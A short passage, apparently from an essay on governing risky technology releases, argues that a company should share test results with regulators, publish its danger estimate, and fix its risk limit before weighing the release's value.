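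The company could use those months to give its test results to regulators at home and abroad, and to publish its estimate of the danger. If no government had responded by the end of the tests, the directors would have to apply one of the other rules themselves. They would do so more honestly if they had set their limit on the risk before they saw how much the release was worth.
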